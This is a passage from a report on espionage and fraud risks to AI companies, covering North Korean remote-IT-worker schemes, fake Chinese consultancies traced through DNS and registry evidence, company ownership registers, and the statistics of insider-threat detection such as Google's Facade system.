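38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes three phases: building a false persona, applying for work and moving the money. A stolen identity is useful in the first phase because a background check on the name and social security number returns a real person's history, often a clean one. Some workers also pay to use a helper's professional networking account, which may show years of ordinary activity.

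Staffing agencies and brokers help with the second phase. If an agency supplies the programmer, the company whose data is at stake may never have checked the programmer's documents itself, and may assume that the agency did. The client was even further removed from the worker in the case of Minh Vong, from Maryland. A technology firm in Virginia hired him and assigned him to a software contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, but a North Korean in China did the work. Vong received a 15-month sentence, according to *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력* (설, 2026), which also quotes an FBI official who said in July 2026 that the bureau had just found another North Korean remote worker doing federal work.

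The employer then posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A helper receives it, connects it to the internet and lets the worker abroad control it, so that the employer sees an American IP address. Investigators call a home with several of these machines a "laptop farm". The FBI says the teams now prefer many small farms to a few large ones, so that they lose less in a single raid.

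Wages go to an account that a helper controls or has lent to the worker, and the helper takes a fee and forwards the rest. Some of the money then moves on as cryptocurrency. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering millions of dollars in this way. The Treasury also named a North Korean who allegedly supervised workers in Russia and made sure they met their earnings targets.

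An indictment that American prosecutors announced the same month has all these parts, though no court has yet tested the allegations. It charges 14 people, ten of them in China, with obtaining jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 to 2025 and earning about $3 million, according to the Justice Department (2026). The employers included health care, communications and manufacturing companies. Prosecutors say that Michael Bostelle of Pennsylvania lent his name and a fraudulent driving licence to help one worker get hired, and that Juan Pena Carrillo of Texas hosted laptops and received about $190,000 from five employers. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that another American, whom prosecutors have not charged, allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names.

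### Companies, workers and money

Christina Chapman's case is the largest in America to have ended in a sentence. From her home in Arizona, she helped North Korean workers use the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at more than 300 organisations. The workers earned over $17 million, and she was sentenced to more than eight years in prison, NBC News reports. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who rented out stolen identities to such workers, was sentenced to five years in 2026. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, notes that courts have sentenced several other Americans, including a serving soldier. Almost all the people in prison are helpers, because most of the programmers live where American police can't reach them.

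The money averages about $43,000 per employer in the October indictment and about $57,000 in Chapman's case, or roughly four to six months' pay at a salary of $120,000. Some of the jobs were probably part-time, and investigators may not have traced every payment. Even so, the averages suggest that many of these workers don't last long with one employer. If a company's most valuable knowledge takes time to reach, they may be gone before they get to it.

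National totals are much less certain. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that there were about 3,000 of these workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea. The US Treasury put their 2024 earnings at nearly $800 million (cited in Hyde, 2026, *FBI*). If both estimates were right, the average worker brought in about $200,000 that year. Someone holding several jobs at once could earn that much, but the average is high enough to suggest that the panel's estimate was too low or the Treasury's was too high.

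Eleven governments estimated in September 2026 that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean labourers abroad had earned $450–800 million in 2025. Their estimate, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), covers overseas labour in general, including people who assemble drones in Russian factories for about $7,500 a year, and doesn't count IT workers separately.

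In September 2026 FBI agents visited more than 40 homes in Texas, and over the whole operation they seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices. CrowdStrike, the security company that helped them, expects the operation to have only a limited effect, mostly around the places raided.

### What the workers did once inside

Most of these workers did the job, or paid someone else to do it, and sent the wages home. The FBI says some teams now pass entire jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. The employer's systems are then open to someone the employer doesn't know and the impostor may barely know.

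Even the wage earners can expose an employer's secrets. According to the FBI, most of them must record their screens so that their superiors can check a day's work, and the recordings stay on the worker's own machine. Anything shown on screen, including source code and internal discussions, therefore leaves the company even if nobody meant to steal it. At an AI laboratory, a few months of recordings could contain failed experiments and training settings. Nobody has shown that North Korea searches the recordings for such material.

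According to the Daily Times, investigators found that some workers had deliberately copied intellectual property, confidential business records and internal messages, and in some cases had threatened to publish them unless the company paid. The FBI has also seen threats against managers after a worker was dismissed, and workers who paid helpers to intimidate a company in person.

CrowdStrike attributes about half of the intrusions it documented at American technology companies in a year to North Koreans posing as remote workers or recruiters, according to ARY News' *North Korean hackers behind half of US tech cyber intrusions, CrowdStrike reveals* (2026). It counted only "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions, in which a person types commands rather than relying on automated malware. Since the figure combines planted workers with fake recruiters, the share that involved planted workers is unknown.

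The clearest case involving AI is that of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. It was one of more than 100 companies where a scheme had placed workers, according to charges American prosecutors announced in June 2025. They alleged that between January and April 2024 someone abroad used the contractor's laptop to open its files without permission and took technical data, some of it subject to American arms-export controls. Taking such data is closer to espionage than collecting a salary is. But the published allegations don't show that North Korea chose the company for its AI, and a worker who applies to hundreds of employers will sometimes be hired by one with military secrets.

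There is some evidence that the workers are increasingly interested in AI companies. Okta, which sells login and identity software, traced more than 130 identities linked to the scheme to over 6,500 job interviews by mid-2025, and saw interviews at AI companies rise sharply from 2023. Those companies were also hiring fast and paying well, which would be enough to attract someone with an earnings target. The workers are also moving into other fields, including healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

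### Generated applications and altered faces

Poor English and a thin CV used to expose many impostors. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued by eleven governments in July, still lists awkward, machine-translated phrasing as a warning sign, but adds that language models can now produce convincing profiles. The North Korean workers use AI to write CVs and build fake developer profiles, which lets one team apply for far more jobs.

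Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to prepare for technical interviews and, once hired, to do their daily work. It said some appeared unable to write code or professional English without Claude. If that is right, North Korea no longer needs to train each worker for years, and a coding test taken at home reveals little about the person taking it.

Altering a face on a live call has also become easier. In April 2025 a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, with no experience of image manipulation and a five-year-old computer, took just over an hour to create a false face that worked in real time. This demonstration doesn't show how often applicants do this, but American officials have since reported face-swapping in real interviews. Since May 2026 CrowdStrike has found a simpler deception, which uses a video capture device that the computer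 recognises as a webcam. The workers reused the same device in several jobs, which gave investigators a way to connect them.

The FBI says the workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings and even take drug tests or give fingerprints, and that they look for people who are short of money. Software that detects altered video cannot catch this, because the face on camera is real. Paying helpers seems to have become worthwhile because employers' defences have improved.

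### What Anthropic disclosed

Before its November 2026 listing, Anthropic told investors about applicants with false identities and said it expected more, according to Constantin. This disclosure is one item in a very long list of warnings (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

The statement gives no number, dates or country, and leaves open whether Anthropic hired anyone involved. "Targeted" would fit both a single forged CV that a recruiter rejected and an impostor who worked there for a month. North Korea is a reasonable guess because its workers apply to so many companies, but ordinary fraudsters also use false names to get well-paid remote jobs. Anthropic would probably have had to tell investors about any major theft by such a person that it knew of, but it had no duty to describe failed applications.

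### Checks at hiring

No single check catches every impostor, and the FBI advises employers to combine several and repeat them after hiring. The table gives a rough judgement of what each check can do. A "paid stand-in" is a real person who lends their own name and face while someone else does the work.

| Check | Stolen or invented identity | Paid stand-in | True identity, hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
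| Identity document compared with a live face | Often catches it | No | No |
| First day and laptop collection in person | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Location and remote control of the laptop | Often | Often | No |
| References contacted independently | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Declared jobs, funding and affiliations | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

A document proves little unless someone compares it with the person presenting it. E-Verify, the American government's system for confirming the right to work, checks an applicant's details against official records, and stolen details can match. The employer therefore needs to examine the original document with its holder present, and later confirm that the same person comes to meetings. Vong's case shows why the later check matters. The Virginia firm's chief executive had interviewed him by video and seen his genuine passport and driving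 licence, but someone else was going to write the software.

Asking new employees to collect their laptop at an office is harder to defeat, because someone abroad can't do it themselves. They could still send a stand-in, who might then take the laptop home and connect it for them. An unscheduled technical conversation in person is a better test, since the stand-in would have to explain work they haven't done. A flight and a day with the team is a small expense for an AI laboratory that pays very high salaries.

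The laptop's internet address shows only where the laptop is, so employers also need to look for remote-control software and for attached hardware that lets another computer operate the machine. In 2025, Amazon found an impostor hired through a contractor because keystrokes from a laptop in Arizona took more than 110 milliseconds to reach the company's systems, instead of the few tens of milliseconds expected from someone typing at the laptop. A delay can have innocent causes, such as a poor connection, so it justifies investigating a worker but not dismissing them.

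Device checks can also catch someone who passed the interviews. KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired an impostor in 2024 after four video interviews and a clean background check on a stolen identity. The company's security software raised an alarm when the impostor's new laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4 cut off access before any data was lost.

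References work only if the employer finds the contact details itself, for example through the former company's main switchboard, because the applicant may have supplied a friend's number. In research, a former supervisor or co-author can describe what the applicant did and may recognise the applicant on a call. An impostor can copy a publication list but will struggle to find colleagues who remember working with them on the papers.

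Different departments are responsible for these checks. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers this a problem for recruiting, human resources and contractor oversight as well as security staff. A recruiter may notice that an applicant's voice has changed between interviews, while payroll sees a bank account in another name and IT sees remote-control software. Each of these signs usually has an innocent explanation, and they become persuasive only when someone puts them together.

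The FBI warns that aggressive screening is unusually likely to reject honest applicants. Blocklists of names are especially unreliable, because an impostor can switch to a new name, while employers may block the person whose identity was stolen.

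## Finding out who is behind a company or a job offer

Someone with a job offer can check who is behind it, and the method depends on what the employer is hiding. Some of the consultancies described earlier exist only as websites, so the useful evidence is technical. Others, like the alleged front companies in Taiwan, are real businesses with an office and staff, but their owners are hard to identify.

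Investigators of fake consultancies usually want to establish that the firms are fake, that one operator runs them all, and that an intelligence service directs the operator. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, but news reports often treat them as one. For example, an invented chief executive shows that a firm is fake, but not that an intelligence service is behind it, because an ordinary fraudster could also have invented him.

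### Traces that connect websites

An investigation often begins with one suspicious site. Every website runs on a server, a computer with a numerical internet address, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the site's name into that address. Some security companies keep past DNS records, a service called *passive DNS*. An investigator can use these records to find which server a site used last year, then list the other sites that were on it at the time.

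Two websites on the same server are more likely to be connected if the server hosts few others. Cheap hosting companies put hundreds of unrelated customers on one IP address, so a shared address is weak evidence of a connection. If a server holds only five sites, one person or company probably rents it. Citizen Lab's *Paperwall* (2024), a study of Chinese websites that posed as local news outlets, used this reasoning. Most of an initial 74 sites led back to three addresses, which hosted fewer than 100 domains in total.

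The investigator then looks for other links. Registration records give a domain's registration date and sometimes the owner's name or country, though many honest owners hide these last two. Mail records show which company handles a site's email. Security certificates, the files that let browsers open an encrypted connection, can also link sites, because unrelated firms seldom share one.

The web pages may contain reused job descriptions, stolen photographs or an odd design feature shared with other sites. Their source code may include a programmer's comments, and the administration software may have a Chinese language pack installed. These clues indicate which language the developer worked in, but they don't establish that the developer was in China, since someone in Singapore or Vancouver could also work in Chinese.

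The country where a website is registered can also be misleading about who runs it. One of the 13 domains that the FBI seized in June 2026 copied the name, logo and content of Horizzen, a real consultancy in Brisbane, which began hearing from job applicants it had not sought. intelNews' *Probe uncovers network of fake websites enticing Westerners to spy for China* (2026) reports that the fake site was registered in India, and similar sites in Pakistan and Thailand. The FBI's affidavit placed the seized sites in Arizona, New York, Germany and Britain, according to The Washington Times (2026). The FBI believes the person or group directing the operation is in none of these places.

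### The Smiao network

FDD (2025) gives an example of this method. Its analysts were searching LinkedIn for jobs in geopolitical risk when they found RiverMerge Strategies, which claimed to have offices in Colorado and Singapore. They used passive DNS records to trace its website to a server owned by Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. The records showed only five sites on that server between December 2024 and March 2025. Four belonged to supposed consultancies or headhunters: RiverMerge, Dustrategy, Tsubasa Insight in Japan and Wavemax Innov in Singapore. The fifth belonged to Smiao Intelligence, an apparently real Chinese internet company that builds websites.

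Other technical evidence also linked the five sites. Four of them shared a security certificate, and four had used the same small Chinese email provider, an unlikely choice for a firm in Tokyo. Visitors who opened the encrypted version of Tsubasa's, Wavemax's or Smiao's site saw Dustrategy's page instead. An error message on Dustrategy's site showed that the site had tried to access a database table called "tp_smiao". FDD dates this message to 19 March 2024, six days before the date it gives for the domain's registration, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

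The four consultancies were crude fakes. About 90% of the code on Dustrategy's homepage also appears on the homepage of Kforce, a real staffing company. Whoever built Wavemax's site copied a New Jersey roofing company's site and left references to roofing in the code. The logos of RiverMerge's supposed clients were samples that designers had posted online. FDD also ran RiverMerge's articles through an AI-text detector, but such detectors make mistakes, and real consultancies use chatbots too.

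*Secretive Chinese network tries to lure fired US federal workers* (Vicens, 2025), a Reuters story, describes reporters' visits to the Singapore addresses of RiverMerge and Wavemax. RiverMerge's was a hostel on a college campus, where nobody could locate the company, and Wavemax's was a vacant field. When Reuters emailed RiverMerge, a reply from "William Wells" asked whether the reporter was looking for a job. A man listed on LinkedIn as a RiverMerge employee said that an acquaintance he knew as "Eric" and another contact paid him $1,000 or $2,000 every two or three months to post job advertisements. If RiverMerge was a front, he was a cut-out who may have known no more about it than the applicants did.

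All this is strong evidence that the four firms were fake, good evidence that they had a common operator, and weaker evidence of who that operator was. FDD concludes that one or more people associated with Smiao probably created the network for intelligence purposes. But a company that builds websites may also host them for its customers, in which case the shared server, certificate and database name would identify the builder rather than the client. Google Cloud's analysts, for example, found 72 websites from a pro-Beijing influence campaign on infrastructure belonging to Haixun, a Chinese public relations firm, but lacked the evidence to say whether Haixun was involved in the campaign or even aware of it. If the four fake firms in the Smiao case were built for a client, they probably all had the same one, because they recruited similar people.

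FDD argues that the Chinese state directed the firms, mostly because they resemble earlier operations such as Dickson Yeo's. Reuters could not determine whether the firms were linked to the Chinese government, what Smiao's relationship to them was, or whether they had recruited anyone. The Chinese embassy said China was unaware of the entities.

The evidence that the network targeted AI researchers is thin. Dustrategy's website once displayed "case studies" for a networking specialist, a geopolitical risk analyst and an AI researcher, but they were gone by 18 March 2025. FDD inferred that the firm had probably wanted to recruit people with such backgrounds, and its analyst Max Lesser told Reuters that the network was targeting "former government employees and AI researchers". But the memo describes no advertisement for an AI researcher, no message to one and no case of one being recruited.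 The AI researcher case study may also have been copied, since Dustrategy had copied so much from a staffing company.

### Networks found since

FDD (2025) reported in September that it had found another network while investigating Smiao. The network's three supposed research firms shared a mail server that nobody else appeared to use. Their domains were all registered in China within about two months, starting in December 2021. Each site displayed a QR code that only led back to its own homepage, which suggests a common developer. One of the firms, Foresight and Strategy, claimed to be Taiwanese but didn't appear in company databases, and its supposed chief executive was called John Doe. Another firm's portraits of its partners came from website templates and had file names beginning "law-firm".

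FDD left open whether a fourth site was connected to the three. The site had almost the same wording as one of them and the same apparently invented executives, but it ran on different software and shared no server with them. Copying shows only that someone had seen the other site. FDD also found a Beijing web developer's name in the code and withheld it, which was sensible because the developer may only have done a job for a customer.

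Foresight and Strategy advertised a remote analyst job at more than $8,500 a month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings*. Most of the emails the outlet's reporters sent to the network bounced. The reporters couldn't establish a link to the Chinese government, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) couldn't tell whether the operators had contacted or recruited any former officials. Max Lesser, an FDD analyst, pointed out that such operators need only "a low-effort website", not a shell company.

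By February 2026 Lesser had listed more than 100 sites, building on work by the blog Memetic Warfare. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* reports that some gave the impression of being in Boston, Britain or Germany, but that the network included sites registered in China, with Chinese language packs in their administration software. One site's news page carried the same article twice, apparently copied from the Washington newspaper The Hill.

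Lesser warned that the list could contain false positives, according to News Made Clear's *CNN reports possible new website link in FBI inquiry into suspected Chinese* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. Long lists are prone to this because investigators move from site to site. If each step independently has an 80% chance of being right, a site three steps from the start has only about a 51% chance of belonging. The 100 sites are therefore suspicious, but some may have no connection to an intelligence service.

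The case for a company on the list being part of the network is stronger when more than one kind of evidence supports it. FDD had linked Nimbus Hub to the network through hosting, and OpenAI later saw users drafting its recruitment emails. The evidence linking Aspirify Consulting is so far only technical. Lesser found that its site had shared an internet address with a domain the FBI seized for more than a year, and that the two had overlapping email settings. A Singapore government notice of firms facing removal from the register includes a company called Aspirify Consulting Pte Ltd, but nobody has shown that it owns the website.

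The July 2026 discovery began when Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked on social media whether a Singapore advisory firm that was approaching Western analysts was a Chinese front. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes two sites nearly identical to the firm's and a fourth that partly matched. The fourth quoted the charity number of an unrelated London charity, gave phone numbers that regulators reserve for films and television, and listed "recent" publications dated months in the future. All four sites used the same AI website builder, but this is weak evidence of a connection because anyone can use it. FDD acknowledged that the evidence "does not concretely tie the websites to Chinese intelligence".

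### Why technical evidence stops short of a government

A server record can lead to whoever rents the server, who may be a contractor. The *Paperwall* investigation ended at a private PR firm in Shenzhen. In another case from CNN's reporting, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee, received $1,200 for a report to a supposed Malaysian think tank called MRDA. He said he used only public information. Rebekah Brown of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, considers MRDA inauthentic and probably related to China. But she said the group had found no conclusive digital evidence connecting MRDA to the Chinese government, News Made Clear reports.

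The FBI can learn more because it can question recruits and trace payments. *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the FBI's Dan Wierzbicki as saying that much of the information came from people who felt "something didn't seem right", for instance about being paid in cryptocurrency. The affidavit describes seven recruits, but the FBI still believes only that the operators were working "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government, according to *FBI seizes over a dozen websites it says were used by Chinese* (Lybrand). The operators, who deny any government involvement, could themselves be cut-outs who don't know who they are working for.

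Evidence of instructions or money from a known intelligence officer, or an admission like Yeo's, would settle whether an intelligence service is behind a company or job offer. Think tanks and newspapers rarely get such evidence. A researcher with a suspicious offer doesn't need it, since proof that the firm is fake is reason enough to refuse.

### Company registers and their gaps

A real company with a hidden owner passes most of these tests. It has an office, a working telephone and employees one can meet, so the next step is to check a company register. Ordinary registers list directors, an address and sometimes shareholders. Any of these people may be a nominee, so many governments also require companies to report their beneficial owners. A person usually counts as a beneficial owner if they hold about a quarter or more of the shares or votes, or control the company by some other means.

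| | Who must report beneficial owners | Who can see the reports |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state | Authorities, and banks in some circumstances |
| **United Kingdom** | Nearly all British companies | Anyone, free of charge |
| **European Union** | Companies in every member state | Authorities, banks and people with a "legitimate interest" |
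| **Singapore** | Most companies registered there | Authorities |

From January 2024, the US Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to name their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In March 2025, the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, whoever owns it. The companies still covered do not have to report American owners.

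FDD found RiverMerge Strategies LLC on Colorado's register, formed in June 2024 at the Boulder address given on the RiverMerge website. Under the original rule, it had 90 days to report its owners to FinCEN. It would now have nothing to report, even if all its owners lived in Beijing. The change has little direct effect on job applicants, because they could never search FinCEN's database. Colorado does not require such a company to name its owners on the public register. The Boulder address was linked to a registered agent, a business that receives official mail for other companies.

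Britain's company register is the most useful one for an outsider. Anyone can look up a company's "people with significant control", who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes or control the company in another way. Since November 2025 new directors and controllers have had to verify their identity, and existing ones had about a year to do the same. Verification makes it harder to register a false identity, but a nominee standing in for the real owner can still pass with their own passport. A start-up with four equal founders may also have nobody to list, because none of them holds more than 25%.

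The EU planned to open its registers of company owners to everyone, but its highest court ruled in November 2022 that general public access violated owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to write this into their laws. The directive also gives access to some people who are about to do business with a company and want to rule out a link to money laundering. A company's lawyers might qualify on that ground, but a job applicant probably would not.

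Singapore, where several of the fake firms claimed to be based, lets only the authorities see its register of who controls each company. Anyone can buy a company's basic profile, which lists its directors and shareholders. Since 2025 companies have also had to declare which of these directors and shareholders are nominees, and the public can see who is a nominee but not whom they act for.

These systems all depend largely on what the company declares. A shareholder search on Canaan's alleged front in Taiwan might have found only a local citizen. The contract and bank statements would have led to Canaan, so an ownership check also has to cover who funds the company.

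### Checking one offer

Suppose Quillmark Research, an invented Singapore firm, offers an engineer at an AI laboratory $5,000 a month for two reports on efficient model training for "an industrial client". The engineer or the laboratory's legal team can check four things before any work begins.

To find out who owns Quillmark, the engineer asks for its exact registered name and number and looks them up in Singapore's company register. If there is no entry, the firm has lied about being registered there. If there is one, the engineer compares its date, address and directors with what the recruiter said. If the only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands, the engineer can ask who owns that company, and the legal team can demand a signed ownership chart and check every name against American sanctions and export-control lists. A matching entry doesn't prove that the recruiter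 works there, since the real Horizzen would have passed this check too. The engineer should therefore also call the company on a number that didn't come from the offer.

Payments should come from an account in the name of the company on the contract. In the FBI's case, the money came through PayPal from foreign bank cards and overseas accounts, according to FDD. Some honest companies pay through a payroll service, but they can name it in the contract. The legal team can also ask where Quillmark gets its money. If one customer provides nearly all of it, that customer may be the real employer.

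**Who receives the work?** Quillmark should name the client, or at least agree to name it in confidence to the laboratory's lawyers. The contract should forbid using an employer's confidential information and specify who may receive the reports. For a full-time job, the engineer can ask who reviews the code and who attends the weekly meetings. The Blue Ocean engineer learned only after joining that everyone else in his weekly meetings was in Nanjing.

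The best contact is someone whose past other people can confirm, such as a founder whose former colleagues remember her. A video call is weak evidence of identity now that software can swap faces, so an office visit is better. If a contact uses two names, as the recruiter who approached ICIJ's reporters did, the researcher should ask why. Many people use an English name at work, and a genuine employee can usually explain this and point to a former employer who knows them by both names.

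An innocent start-up would fail much of this check, so none of the following features distinguishes it from a front company. Its domain may be three months old, its website may be a template with chatbot-written text, and its registered address may belong to an agent who serves thousands of companies. Its founders may be in "stealth mode", avoiding publicity so that competitors don't learn their plans. Its investors may hold their shares through an offshore fund, and its engineers may work from five countries, including China.

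An honest start-up can usually answer a candidate's questions in private, though. Under a confidentiality agreement, it can show a serious candidate the list of shareholders, introduce an investor and explain an odd payment arrangement. Some will refuse because they are busy or secretive, so a refusal does not justify calling anyone a spy. But it leaves the owner unidentified, and the candidate can turn the offer down and pass the messages to their laboratory's security team, which may have seen the same name in messages to a colleague.

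## Screening and monitoring staff

A security team learns of a suspicious offer only if someone reports it. Otherwise the company has to decide how closely to watch its own employees, nearly all of whom are honest. AI companies are now hiring people for counterintelligence work. Anthropic had hired 33 by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, according to Revelio Labs workforce data cited by Ma. According to Constantin, some of the former American intelligence staff Anthropic has hired work in "internal risk", monitoring the company's own employees.

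### What a company can check

Once a company has confirmed who an applicant is, it can run a background check, which compares the CV with records of degrees, past employers, criminal convictions and sometimes debts. In the United States the applicant has to consent, and can dispute mistakes in the report. A clean result covers only the years before hiring.

Repeated vetting is meant to close that gap. The American government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years, and now searches criminal, financial and other records about them continuously. A private company can repeat its own checks, but it sees far fewer records, even if the government helps some AI companies with vetting, as the June 2026 memorandum proposes. What it finds is also hard to interpret, because debts and divorces are common and hardly anyone who has them turns to espionage.

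Companies can also ask staff to declare outside work, including paid talks, advisory roles and job offers from foreign governments. David Zheng did not tell GE about his invitation to Nanjing. A rule requiring him to declare it might have led someone to ask who was paying before he copied the training documents. Dishonest employees will not comply with such a rule, but it can still reveal approaches to employees who have been deceived, because they have no reason to hide them.

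Monitoring tracks what people do with their access. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as an alarm when someone copies a large amount of code to a personal account, and others learn what is normal for each person and flag departures from it. Somebody has to read the results, but at Twitter, logs had recorded Ali Alzabarah's suspicious look-ups for about a year before managers questioned him.

Even a suspicious-looking log entry can be ambiguous. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a court filing about Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty to the recording charge. According to the filing, he used the company's internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi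 ministers. A Saudi engineer might make those searches for a foreign principal, or because he hoped to join the trip.

A decoy file is a document that nobody needs for their work, such as an invented training plan, placed where a snooper would find it. Opening it sets off an alarm. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, filled a directory with fake papers on missile defence to trace a hacker in West Germany who was selling material to the KGB. The papers kept the hacker connected long enough for the trace to work. A man in Pittsburgh then wrote to the laboratory asking for documents that existed only in the fake files.

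Decoys should cause fewer false alarms than most monitoring, because staff have no reason to open them. But curious employees still open them, and backup software and AI search tools that read everything may too. A decoy also can't reveal an insider who takes only the files they use every day.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told their staff

According to IANS, all three companies gave employees advice about spies in 2026. The advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, but IANS doesn't say which company gave which advice. Some companies had also discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad.

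The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that OpenAI's briefings use historical cases. In one, Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried both women and men to see what tempted the diplomats. Staff at leading laboratories also have to use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport and wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. Their training also covers clothes with the company's logo, because strangers can use the logo to identify whom to approach.

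Privacy screens and clean whiteboards cost almost nothing. Avoiding strangers is less realistic, because researchers go to conferences to meet new people. A ban on sending single men would penalise people for their sex and marital status, and it would not rule out seduction, because married people also have affairs.

The advice that reached the press is mostly about bars and romance, but about half of the reported attempts in the defence figures for fiscal 2024 were résumés or approaches to experts. A briefing that focuses on bars and romance may therefore leave staff unprepared for a polite request to review a report. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, lists warning signs that apply to both romantic and professional approaches: a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues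 and encouragement to keep secrets.

Briefings help only if people then report what they notice. The Google engineer who met a woman at his gym could easily report the encounter because he had done nothing wrong. Reporting is much harder for someone who has already taken $800 for a harmless article, but that person has the most useful information. Under no-blame reporting, the organisation promises not to punish an employee who promptly admits an approach or a small mistake.

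American aviation has done something similar since 1976. Pilots can report their own errors to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty if the error was unintentional and they report it quickly. The protection doesn't cover crimes. A company could similarly forgive a careless conversation but not a sale of code.

Staff also need to see that the organisation acts on their reports. AsiaOne reports that five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had warned leaders and the board about lax security, in some cases before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers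 to security work in August 2026.

### Five insiders among 5,000 employees

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom secretly work for a foreign intelligence service. It screens all of them with a test that catches 90% of these insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The numbers and the test are invented for illustration, and the test is better than most real ones.

On average, the test will flag 4.5 of the five insiders. It will also flag 1% of the 4,995 innocent employees, or about 50 people. Only about 8% of the 54 or so people flagged will therefore be insiders. Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the *base rate*, the share of all employees who are insiders, is as low as one in a thousand.

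The company now gives everyone flagged a second test, which catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. If the two tests' errors are independent, 3.6 insiders and 2.5 innocent people fail both, so about 59% of those flagged twice are insiders.

| | Insiders | Innocent employees | Share who are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first test | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
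| Flagged by both, errors independent | 3.6 | 2.5 | 59% |
| Flagged by both, errors overlapping | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |

Independence is hard to get because one innocent cause can trigger several alarms. An engineer who moves to a new project opens unfamiliar files, downloads a lot and works late. A file-access test and a working-hours test will both flag her, and the second flag adds almost no evidence. If the second test wrongly flags 40% of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 5%, the share of insiders falls to about 15% (last row of the table). An investigator who knows about the first alarm isn't independent either, since he may read an ordinary trip home as confirmation.

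Evidence from two separate sources is better, such as an access log and a concern from a colleague who knows nothing about the log. Even then, the double test misses 1.4 of the five insiders on average. Of the people both tests flag, 59% are insiders, but that share drops to about 22% if the company has only one insider, and no company knows how many it has.

An 8% chance is still 80 times the starting rate, so ignoring the alarm would be foolish. It justifies a quiet look at the records or a conversation about why someone needed a file, but not suspension, because about eleven out of twelve people suspended would be innocent.

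The US National Research Council did a similar calculation for polygraphs in 2003. It imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and calculated that if the test were set to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people would fail. US law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs.

### How well the detectors work

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most realistic measurements available. It describes a system of the same name that Google has used since 2018 to look for insider threats. The system checks whether a person would be expected to open a particular file, rather than how many files they open, because a thief may want only one.

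For each file access, the system builds one numerical summary of the person, based on data such as their team, meetings and code reviews, and another of the file, based on who has opened it before. Training moves the two summaries closer together for real accesses. To create examples of suspicious access without real spies, the engineers paired people with files at random and trained the system to move those summaries apart. The trained system flags an access as an anomaly if the two summaries are far apart, but discards the alarm if several people in similar jobs opened similar files at about the same time, since they probably had a shared reason.

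To test the system, 15 Google employees with an interest in security played insider attackers. They used their existing access to look for sensitive material during Google's normal activity. The system ranked their most suspicious actions among the top three in every million. When it ranked people instead of actions, analysts investigating the ten most suspicious people each day would have reached three or four of the 15 attackers. So with a number of investigations Google could sustain, even a very good detector would have missed more than 70% of them.

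The paper gives a false alarm rate below 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate for the imaginary test above, but this rate applies per day. Ten investigations a day add up to 3,650 a year. At a company with 5,000 staff, the same rate would produce about 180 investigations a year, which is still manageable. The evaluation also relies on the generous assumption that analysts recognise an attacker whenever they look at one.

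Facade's main weakness, as Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't recognise theft that looks like someone's ordinary work. Google relies on other defences for that. The gap matters because an AI researcher who means to betray an employer usually has legitimate access to something valuable. Facade also wasn't designed to judge AI agents, which have no colleagues or meetings to compare.

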